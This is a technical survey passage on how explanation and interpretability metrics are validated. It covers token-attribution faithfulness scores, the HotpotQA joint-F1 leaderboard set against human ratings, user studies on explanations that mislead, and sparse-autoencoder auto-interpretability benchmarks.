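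Several recent papers report many metrics at once. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) introduces a new explainer for text-generating models and finds it best on soft scores, on a second set of five metrics that includes classical removal tests, and in retraining checks. Because scores on removal tests easily rise together, the retraining checks are the most useful of these for confirming the ranking, but the paper prints no figures for them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats comprehensiveness as one of several formal criteria. Such criteria can contradict each other outright, which becomes a practical problem when explaining loan refusals. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) ask authors at least to state their assumptions, including what it means for a feature to be absent.

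*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of the masked-text problem. It compares each set of highlights with 50 random sets of the same size and reports the share it beats, called the win rate. It removes words in two ways, by deleting them and by replacing them with words from other texts. In its worked example, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a confidence of 0.78, and the highlights are "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting all the other words lowers confidence to 0.72 and gives a win rate of 92%, while replacing them lowers confidence to 0.61 and gives a win rate of 68%.

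Across seven language models and four English tasks, the choice between deletion and filler made a large difference in some cases and none in others. For one Llama model on sentence pairs, attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with filler, so the same highlights look either faithful or worse than chance. For a Qwen model on the same task, both gave about 77%. On long film reviews, filler usually gave the higher figure, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review damages the text so badly. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explainer did worse than random highlights, which a raw comprehensiveness score would not have shown.

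Basu and Chakraborty also applied both approaches to 120 cases in which a model reasons in steps and the evaluator removes steps instead of words. A case passed on comprehensiveness, the ERASER-style score, if it scored above 0.5, and on win rate if it scored above 55%. The two verdicts differed in 44% of cases, and 92% of those passed only on comprehensiveness. One Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.96 on a news-classification task but a win rate of 36%, because removing almost any step damaged the output and randomly chosen steps scored just as high. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and different ones would change the 44% and 92% figures.

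Comparing highlights with random ones would expose the simplest version of the Hsia wrapper, which treats all fragments alike and so gives random highlights the same inflated scores. The comparison would miss a wrapper whose detector had learned to tell a particular explainer's highlights from random ones. The win rate is also solvable in Zhou and Shah's sense, since someone could search for the set of words that beats the most random sets. It is safest to use when nobody has chosen the highlights or trained the model to raise it.

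## The HotpotQA leaderboard: a score that drifted from users' judgements

Removal scores require running the model again on altered text. Research on question answering has mostly avoided this extra computation by comparing an explanation with one that people have marked as correct. The best-known score of this kind, joint-F1, has ranked systems on a public leaderboard since 2018. Schuff and colleagues compared it with people's ratings of some of those systems. They found a weak relationship that seemed to weaken further over time, and attributed the decline to Goodhart's law.

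### How joint-F1 combines an answer with its explanation

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced 113,000 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. For each question, a system receives text from ten articles and must return an answer and the sentences that support it. Crowdworkers marked the correct supporting sentences, which researchers call gold sentences.

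The first section's question about the area of the desert around Ghanzi needs two sentences, one that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and one that gives the Kalahari's area. One real system gave the right answer, 900,000 km², but selected only the first of these. The other sentence it selected was about the size of Ghanzi.

Joint-F1 is built from precision, the share of what the system returned that is correct, and recall, the share of the correct material that the system returned. It multiplies the figures for the answer by those for the sentences, and then takes a kind of average:

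P = P(answer) × P(sentences)

R = R(answer) × R(sentences)

joint-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The Kalahari answer is perfect, so its precision and recall are both 1. The system selected two sentences, and one of them is among the two gold sentences, so the explanation's precision and recall are both 0.5. Joint-F1 is therefore 0.5.

Now suppose another system selects both gold sentences but answers "600,000 km²". Half of its answer's words match, so it also scores 0.5. The score doesn't reflect that this system's readers have the evidence to see that the answer is wrong, while readers of the real output have a correct answer that they can't check.

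Multiplying the scores does have a purpose. *Compiled Memory* (2026), a paper about refining the instructions that language-model agents follow, still uses joint-F1 as its main score on HotpotQA. An early version of its method improved the answers but made the selection of supporting sentences worse, and a score for answers alone would not have shown this decline.

### Seventy-five people rate fifteen systems

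Schuff's group had already studied three systems in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020). For the larger study, the group selected ten systems from the leaderboard and built five artificial ones. The artificial systems combined gold or random answers with gold sentences, random sentences or, in one case, every sentence in the ten articles.

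The researchers recruited 75 crowdworkers in the United States and showed each one the output of a single system, with five raters per system. Each rater saw 25 questions from a pool of 100. After each question, raters judged whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide that (utility), and whether it helped them understand how the system reached its answer (consistency). The researchers also recorded how long each question took. At the end, raters scored the system's usability and the mental effort it required.

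The table shows some of the results, with submission dates from the HotpotQA leaderboard. LocA, an automatic score from the 2020 study, measures whether the system's answer appears in the sentences it selected. It is I / (A + O), where A is the number of answers, I is the number found inside the selected sentences and O is the number found outside them. The Kalahari output would score 0 on LocA because neither selected sentence contains the area. Utility and consistency run from 1 to 7, and usability from 0 to 100. Higher is better in every column.

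| System | Submitted | Joint-F1 | LocA | Utility | Consistency | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompRC | Feb 2019 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 78.3 |
| GRN | Mar 2019 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 68.3 |
| SAE | Aug 2019 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 86.7 |
| HGN | Sep 2019 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 90.0 |
| Longformer | May 2020 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 86.7 |
| IRC | Jun 2020 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 83.3 |
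| AMGN | Nov 2020 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 86.7 |
| S2G-large | Jan 2021 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 88.3 |
| Text-CAN | Feb 2021 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 86.7 |
| FE2H on ALBERT | Jan 2022 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 97.5 |
| Gold answers, gold sentences | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 83.3 |
| Gold answers, all sentences | – | 0.12 | 1.00 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 85.8 |
| Gold answers, random sentences | – | 0.00 | 0.03 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
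| Random answers, gold sentences | – | 0.02 | 0.12 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| Random answers, random sentences | – | 0.00 | 0.11 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |

Raters noticed when explanations were useless. Replacing gold sentences with random ones cut consistency from 6.1 to 2.3, even though the answers were still correct. When random answers were paired with gold sentences, Joint-F1 was almost zero but utility was 5.4, presumably because good evidence helps people see that an answer is wrong.

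Schuff and colleagues measured agreement between automatic scores and ratings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that have the same order under both measures minus the share that have opposite orders. If there are no ties, τ = 0.5 means that three pairs out of four have the same order. Joint-F1 had a moderate correlation with consistency, but most correlations between automatic scores and ratings were below 0.5. Schuff and colleagues cite earlier work that found something similar for free-text explanations. In one study, the best of eleven automatic scores had a correlation of 0.39 with human ratings, while two human ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

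They also ran a factor analysis, which groups measures that tend to rise and fall together. It produced four groups:

- all the automatic scores for answers, together with people's judgements of correctness;
- the scores for supporting sentences, together with joint-F1;
- consistency, usability and utility, together with LocA and the precision and recall versions of the joint score;
- the two measures of explanation length.

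Joint-F1 therefore shares no group with any human rating. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the analysis places each measure in the group it fits best, and joint-F1 fits its own group only moderately, with a loading of 0.55 (a loading is a measure's correlation with its group). Joint precision and joint recall, which are used to calculate joint-F1, are in the same group as the ratings. The automatic answer scores fit their group far better, with loadings of at least 0.97, and people's judgements of correctness have a loading of 0.80 on that group. So the leaderboard had a reasonable proxy for whether people would find an answer correct, but no comparable proxy for whether they would find an explanation good.

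### Did joint-F1 lose its value as a target?

To look for Goodhart's law, Schuff and colleagues computed the correlation between joint-F1 and the ratings for systems submitted within a twelve-month window, which they moved forward in time. The correlations fell from moderately positive to low, and sometimes negative. They interpret this to mean that joint-F1 reflected what people value reasonably well for the early systems, but stopped doing so as developers built new systems to raise it.

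The small number of systems is a serious problem for this reading. By the dates on the HotpotQA leaderboard, no twelve-month window contains more than five of the ten systems, and the last windows contain only two. With two systems, the correlation between average scores can only be 1 or −1, unless there is a tie. Correlations computed from individual ratings are less extreme, but they still compare only two systems. Schuff and colleagues checked by simulation that 20 questions were enough for stable correlations, but this does not address the small number of systems or raters.

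The later systems were also harder to tell apart. The first four have average consistency ratings of 5.0, 5.4, 5.9 and 6.3, in the same order as their joint-F1 scores. The five submitted between May 2020 and February 2021 all average between 5.8 and 6.1, in nearly the reverse order of their joint-F1 scores. Individual consistency ratings had a standard deviation of 2.13, so the average of a system's 125 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.2 if the ratings were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because the ratings come from just five people, so the order of these five systems could easily be due to chance. Once most systems are good enough to get about 6 out of 7, correlations will fall whether or not anyone has been targeting the score.

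Because each system had its own five raters, low ratings could reflect either a strict group of raters or a bad system. AMGN has the highest joint-F1 of those five later systems and the lowest utility and consistency, so it contributes a lot to the negative correlation. Its correctness ratings are also odd. They average 0.9 in the paper on a scale that goes up to 2, below the 1.0 for random answers, although AMGN's answers score 0.83 on answer-F1. The only other system below 1.0 is DecompRC, also at 0.9. Perhaps the researchers coded these two systems differently. DecompRC had the lowest joint-F1 in the first window and AMGN the highest in a later one, so such an error would make the correlation between joint-F1 and correctness ratings look stronger early on and weaker later.

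IRC's mismatch looks more genuine. Its joint-F1 is only 0.59, but its raters gave it 6.3 for utility, as high as any system. IRC selects 2.9 sentences per question on average, compared with 2.4 in the gold data. Joint-F1 penalises extra sentences, while people may not mind one more. That would be a flaw the score had from the beginning, so Goodhart's law isn't needed to explain the mismatch.

The decline is therefore consistent with Goodhart's law but doesn't prove it. A better test would include many more systems, have the same people rate early and late ones, and track a second automatic score that no developer was trying to raise. If only joint-F1 lost its correlation with the ratings, the most likely cause would be that developers were trying to raise it. HotpotQA may no longer attract enough new systems for such a test, since the top entry in the setting that Schuff and colleagues studied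 dates from August 2023.

Schuff and colleagues suggest that using several automatic scores might have slowed the decline. Nobody seems to have tested this on HotpotQA, but a related experiment is discouraging. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven automatic metrics with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different output. For example, an explanation might show that the model would classify a mushroom as edible if its odour were different. Only one metric correlated significantly with overall ratings across all the explanations, at 0.31. People preferred explanations with fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but tended to prefer more comprehensive ones for obesity predictions.

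Liedeker and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics. Most predictions were worse than always guessing the average rating. In the example they examine most closely, the best combination used three metrics and explained a third of the variation in satisfaction, and adding more metrics made the prediction worse. Reporting more metrics therefore doesn't guarantee a closer match to people's judgements. The other metrics may still contain useful information, because a model with seven inputs is likely to overfit when each dataset has only 25 to 30 explanations.

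### Rankings that change with the criterion

If automatic scores and ratings disagree, the choice of score affects which system wins. Schuff and colleagues ranked the systems by five criteria. Their most striking case is S2G-large, which ranks fourth among the real systems on joint-F1, third on usability and last on LocA.

The LocA result is probably a measurement error, however. On the HotpotQA leaderboard, S2G-large returned exactly the gold answer and exactly the gold sentences for 45.8% of the questions. Gold answers nearly always appear in gold sentences, so these questions alone should give it a LocA of about 0.3, even if every other answer lay outside the sentences it selected, but the published figure is 0.12. Two other versions of S2G have almost the same LocA, again despite normal scores on everything else. Schuff and colleagues didn't know where in the articles each system had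 found its answer, so they searched for the answer as a string of text. That search would fail if, for instance, S2G returned its answers in lower case.

Other disagreements don't depend on S2G. HGN is fifth among the real systems on joint-F1 but second on both LocA and usability, and Longformer is third on joint-F1 but second to last on LocA. But FE2H on ALBERT is the best real system by all five criteria, so a system can have a high joint-F1 and also please people.

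The gold explanations rank first on every automatic criterion but only ninth of fourteen on usability (eighth in the paper's text). They rank just below the system that returns every sentence, which gives people about 924 words to read instead of 58. Schuff and colleagues conclude that the dataset's designers and the raters had different ideas of what users need.

That conclusion depends on very small differences. The usability score comes from four statements that each person rates from 1 to 7, so five raters can give a system at most 120 points above the minimum. The gold explanations received 100 points, the system with every sentence 103, and four of the real systems 104 each. If one person had rated one statement four points higher, the gold explanations would have tied for fourth place. On the two ratings specifically about explanations, people rated the gold sentences higher than the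 full text, by 6.2 to 5.6 on utility and 6.1 to 5.0 on consistency.

Schuff and colleagues propose a leaderboard based on Pareto fronts, which ranks systems on several scores without averaging them into one.

### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

A leaderboard that ranked systems by people's ratings would also rely on a proxy, if the purpose of an explanation is to help people make better decisions.

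In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. One version explained its recommendation by listing the main ingredients it had recognised, and the other by showing four photographs of meals it had identified as similar. Sixty-five people used both versions.

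Most participants preferred the ingredient lists (63%), found them more helpful (68%) and trusted them more (65%). When the AI was right, people answered correctly about equally often with ingredients (81%) and photographs (78%). When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with ingredients, compared with 63% with photographs. In one example, the AI mistakes churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and four pictures of fries make the mistake fairly easy to spot.

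So people did worse with the version they preferred, but only when the AI made a mistake. Because the AI was usually right, overall accuracy was nearly the same, roughly 73% with ingredients and 74% with photographs. Reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden the difference. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

People's preferences also depended on the task, so ratings from one task may not show which explanation people would prefer in another. In a second experiment, 183 people were told the fat content and had to predict what the AI would decide. This tests simulatability, or how well an explanation lets someone predict a model's behaviour. They were right 64% of the time with either version, but this time 62% preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people predicting the AI have to study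 the explanations, so they prefer the kind that takes less effort, while people making their own decisions can skip that work and accept the recommendation. They didn't test this directly.

Explanations with no useful content can also satisfy people. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people learned to choose the age at which someone should start claiming a US Social Security pension. After each practice question, one group read an empty explanation, for example that filing at 70 gives this person the most benefits in the long run. A second group read a reason they could reuse, for example that people with long lifespans should file later to get larger monthly payments. A third group got no explanations. Everyone then took a test without help.

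The average error on the test was 2.52 years for people who had read useful explanations, 3.05 years for those who had read empty ones and 2.87 years for those who had read none. Yet the first two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent. (The test for equality only just reached significance, and it counted any difference below half a point on a seven-point scale as equal.)

However, people who felt that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), as did those who said the explanations had given them insight (−0.32). Satisfaction with the agent, measured with statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", did not correlate significantly with error, so the wording of the question seems to matter. But people answered these questions after a test that had shown them their errors, so they may have been rating their own results more than the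 explanations. Shymanski and colleagues favour that interpretation.

Language models raise the stakes, because they can write a persuasive justification for a wrong answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Half the answers were wrong. Twenty-five people saw each type of explanation and judged whether the answers were correct:

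| Explanation shown | Responses rating it helpful | Wrong answers accepted (lower is better) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Model's full reasoning | 56.5% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People most often found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but it also led them to accept the most wrong answers. The full reasoning had the lowest helpfulness rating but tied for the best accuracy. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly, compared with 67% when they didn't find it helpful.

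These differences are suggestive at best, because each figure for wrong answers accepted comes from about 100 judgements, and the 11-point gap between the two kinds of argument has a standard error of about 7 points. The general pattern also appears in other studies. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people tried to work out from explanations what goal an AI agent was pursuing, and their confidence and sense of understanding didn't track their accuracy. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites comparative work in which people's sense that a system was explainable correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with task accuracy.

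Ratings and benefits can also agree. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) compared an automatic score, ratings and performance. They used 1,200 sets of directions that people had written to guide a partner to hidden treasure on a map, rather than explanations of AI models. To score the directions, a language model translated them into a plan, and a simulated agent tried to follow it. The score rewarded reaching the treasure and penalised long routes and having to reinterpret the directions. One group of people rated a selection of good, medium and bad directions, and another group of 150 used them. Directions with higher scores got better ratings, and each step up in quality shortened people's routes by 3.65 moves on average.

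Two features of this study may explain the agreement. The score came from simulating what people would do with the directions, not from comparing them with a reference answer. And the raters could use the map to check whether the directions led to the treasure, while Palod's participants had no such way to check a physics answer. The directions also differed clearly in quality, and nobody had written them to raise the score.

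Even here, Zhou and colleagues found exceptions. Raters liked 15 sets of directions that the simulated agent often failed to follow, and gave lower ratings to 19 that it followed well. The 15 were more than twice as long and more often included exact step counts. Writers competing for ratings might therefore add detail that makes directions look careful without making them easier to follow.

All nine practitioners and researchers interviewed for *ExCritique* (2026) said that automated judges and metrics were becoming a popular way to measure explanation quality. One of them, an associate professor, typically collects human annotations for a small subset of the data and compares them with the automated results. Schuff and colleagues recommend repeating such comparisons periodically, because a score's validity can change. Given Buçinca's results, the comparison should also include a task in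 which the AI is sometimes wrong, with separate results for those cases.

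## Sparse autoencoders: automatic scores tested against random networks and known answers

The explanations in the previous sections each account for a single output, so researchers can ask people to rate a sample of them. That is impractical for the units inside a language model, because one layer can yield hundreds of thousands of them. Researchers therefore have one language model write descriptions of the units and another grade them. Nobody knows the correct descriptions, so the grades are hard to check. Researchers can test them by computing the same grades for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, or by building artificial data with a known answer.

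### Training a sparse autoencoder

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token in the text. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more concepts than the list has entries by giving each concept a direction, a fixed pattern across the whole list. Only a few concepts are present at a time, so an activation is the sum of a few of these patterns. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE (unrelated to the HotpotQA system of that name), is a small network meant to recover the patterns.

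It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list z, which gives the strength of each latent. The decoder turns z back into an approximation of the activation, x̂:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and training adjusts all four. Each column of D is one latent's direction, so the decoder multiplies every direction by its latent's strength and adds up the results. In the original design, training minimises

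loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the latents' strengths. Take an activation with two entries, (3, 4), and three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly from the first two latents, at strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, at strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single latent. Many newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps only the strongest few for each activation, and BatchTopK applies the limit on average over a batch.

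This loss has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that a sparse reconstruction will also be interpretable, so they are optimising a proxy before anyone has graded a description. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which the proxy can fail. An SAE with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, yet give no insight into the model. Sparsity also encourages odd divisions of concepts. Every pig is a mammal, so latents for "pig" and "mammal" would both be active on a text about pigs. The SAE can activate fewer latents by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead, an effect called feature absorption.

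### Describing and grading the latents

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out a pipeline that many later papers use. They run a language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they give 40 short passages with the active tokens marked to Llama 3.1 70B and prompt it for a description. Describing a million latents costs about $200. If the passages are only those where the latent is most active, the description tends to be precise but too narrow, while passages from the whole range of activation strengths can make it too vague.

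A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active, and the accuracy of its predictions is the auto-interpretability score. Three versions are common:

- In simulation, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the grader predicts how active the latent is at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity.
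- In detection, the grader reads whole passages and decides which of them activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, the passages have some tokens marked, and the grader decides whether the marks are on the right ones.

Researchers often report detection and fuzzing scores as the probability that the grader rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect grading gives 1.

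The detection score depends as much on the passages that don't activate the latent as on those that do. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it may still get an excellent detection score. Suppose the grader sees 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones. All of the first 50 contain "stop" and few of the random ones do, so the grader is nearly always right. If the other 50 passages all contained "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it, the same description would do no better than guessing. SAEBench uses random passages, which gives an advantage to any latent that depends on a particular word, even when the description misses the rest of the pattern.

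### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

If auto-interpretability scores show that an SAE has found what a model learned, they should be low for a model that hasn't learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several variants of each:

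- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread, and a version of this that kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network);
- a control, in which each token got a new random embedding every time it occurred, so that even the same word never looked the same twice.

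Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents sampled from each SAE and graded the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection produced similar results. The score measures something, since it separated the control from the trained and randomised networks. But scoring well only required a network to treat the same word consistently, which a random network also does.

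The latents of the randomised and trained models looked different. In a randomised Pythia-6.9B, one latent was active on "small", and another on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama wrongly described the second as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. A latent from the trained model was active on words like "Development" and "Authority" in passages about the economy.

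To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues computed how widely each latent's activity was spread over tokens. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of its activity that fall on each distinct token, the spread is the entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A latent that is active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. The two measures together separate the three kinds of network, as neither does alone:

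| Network | Auto-interpretability score | Spread over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Randomised | Often similarly high | Low |
| Control | Near chance | High |

Only the trained model had latents with both a wide spread and a high score. These latents responded to many different words, and a description still captured what the words had in common. A wide spread alone isn't a sign of quality, since it was also common in the control.

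Despite these results, the SAEs may have been right about the random networks. Suppose an activation is a sparse sum of features, x = Fa, where the columns of F are the features' directions and a is a list of strengths, mostly zero. A layer with random weights W turns it into Wx = (WF)a. This changes the directions but not the strengths, so an SAE can still find the features. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplications. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps seemed to keep the sparse structure, and perhaps added some of their own. On this reading, text is full of sparse structure, random networks pass it on, and the SAE describes it correctly. A latent for "small" in a random network is then real, and "adjectives describing size" is a fair description of it, but a high score isn't evidence that the model learned the concept.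 Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

The effect was weaker in small models. Randomised versions of Pythia-70M scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that the scores clearly separated trained from random networks with a single layer. SAE size may be part of the reason. Heap and colleagues used 64 latents per activation entry, or about 33,000 latents for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger SAEs had room for a latent for every token. However, in a check on Pythia-1B, SAEs with two latents per entry reconstructed activations much worse but got similar auto-interpretability scores. The number of latents therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the scores didn't reflect a large drop in quality on another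 dimension.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version never updated the decoder, so each latent kept the random direction it started with. Another never updated the encoder's weights, which decide which texts activate a latent. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

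For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on auto-interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match trained SAEs on all the standard metrics.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that stays within the 0.8 limit can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target, so training can move it a long way towards a real feature. The stricter versions, which fix the decoder or the encoder completely, did noticeably worse on some metrics. They explained about 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen SAE and 85% for the trained one. With a fixed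 encoder, only about 30% of latents had an auto-interpretability score above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

Sparse probing, a test of how well a few latents can identify a concept such as positive sentiment, was the least sensitive. With only the best latent, the trained SAE and the one with a fixed decoder both scored 0.70, and the one with a fixed encoder scored 0.65. Fixing the decoder made no difference because the test depends only on when latents are active, and the encoder, which determines this, was still trained. The score with a fixed encoder is more worrying because, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by luck.

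### SAEBench and its eight metrics

By the time of these experiments, researchers already had an alternative to relying on one number. Karvonen and colleagues had built SAEBench because most papers on new SAE designs reported little beyond reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics:

- **Loss recovered** measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation.
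- **Automated interpretability** is a detection score.
- **Sparse probing** is the concept test described above.
- **Feature absorption** looks for gaps in a general latent, such as one for words starting with S that is inactive on a few of them.
- **RAVEL** edits latents to change one fact and not others, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.
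- **Unlearning** suppresses latents to remove knowledge of biology without harming other knowledge.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that confuses two things, such as profession and gender, because all the doctors in its training data were men. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much the classifier improves.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a classifier for each of several professions, removes the latents that matter most to one of them, and checks that the others still work.

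Karvonen and colleagues did not combine the eight metrics into one score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs. Their main result supports this decision. Matryoshka SAEs must reconstruct activations from small subsets of their latents as well as from the full set. They reconstructed slightly less well than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight metrics, so someone who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected them.

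In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, used three tests to check whether the suite's metrics work. The tests covered SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and two kinds of sparse probing. The second kind, sae-probes, was added to SAEBench after publication and uses 113 datasets, while the first uses 5.

### Scoring the same SAE again

The first test scores one SAE five times with different random seeds. The SAE doesn't change, so any variation is noise in the metric. Chanin used a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents. For SCR and TPP, the number in the table is how many latents the test removes. The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score for a single run of each to establish a difference at the usual 95% level.

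| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the gap would have to be almost as large as the score. Averaging can also hide noise. RAVEL's overall score had a standard deviation of just 0.001, but the two scores it averages had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, so they must have moved in opposite directions from run to run.

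The automated interpretability score looks steady here because it is averaged over 1,000 latents. In another of Chanin's experiments, its standard deviation was about 0.01 with 200 latents, the number Korznikov and colleagues used. The gap of 0.02 they found between trained and soft-frozen SAEs could therefore be noise, or the true difference could be somewhat larger.

Scores for individual latents are much less stable, as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) show in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. Their reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means that each latent keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that the change reshuffles the scores completely. For Pythia-160M, they found:

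| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random choice of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

A latent may legitimately score differently on computer code and on encyclopedia articles, but its score shouldn't depend on which passages are randomly chosen. Under simulation, that random choice nearly erased the differences between latents. For both simulation and detection, the ten best latents from one choice of passages overlapped with the ten best from another about as often as expected by chance. The averages didn't show this instability, since mean detection scores stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 for all four sources of text.

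Even rewording a description without changing its meaning strongly affected its fuzzing score, which is the score Heap and colleagues mainly used. Their finding probably still holds, because it concerns averages over 100 latents and detection scores also supported it. However, they estimated the uncertainty between runs only for the smallest model.

Anyone who picks out individual latents to study or to control a model's behaviour has more reason to worry, as does anyone who compares scores from different papers. On all four metrics that van der Ben and colleagues tested, including one called purity, the pipeline accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did.

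### Artificial data with known features

A metric can produce consistent scores that are wrong. To check for this, researchers need data whose true features are known, which they can create by generating the activations themselves.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a small test of SAEs on synthetic data with known features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each activation from about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs with the correct number of latents and level of sparsity. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, which would usually count as reasonably good reconstruction, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic version, where some features were far rarer than others, each of the four designs explained about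 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

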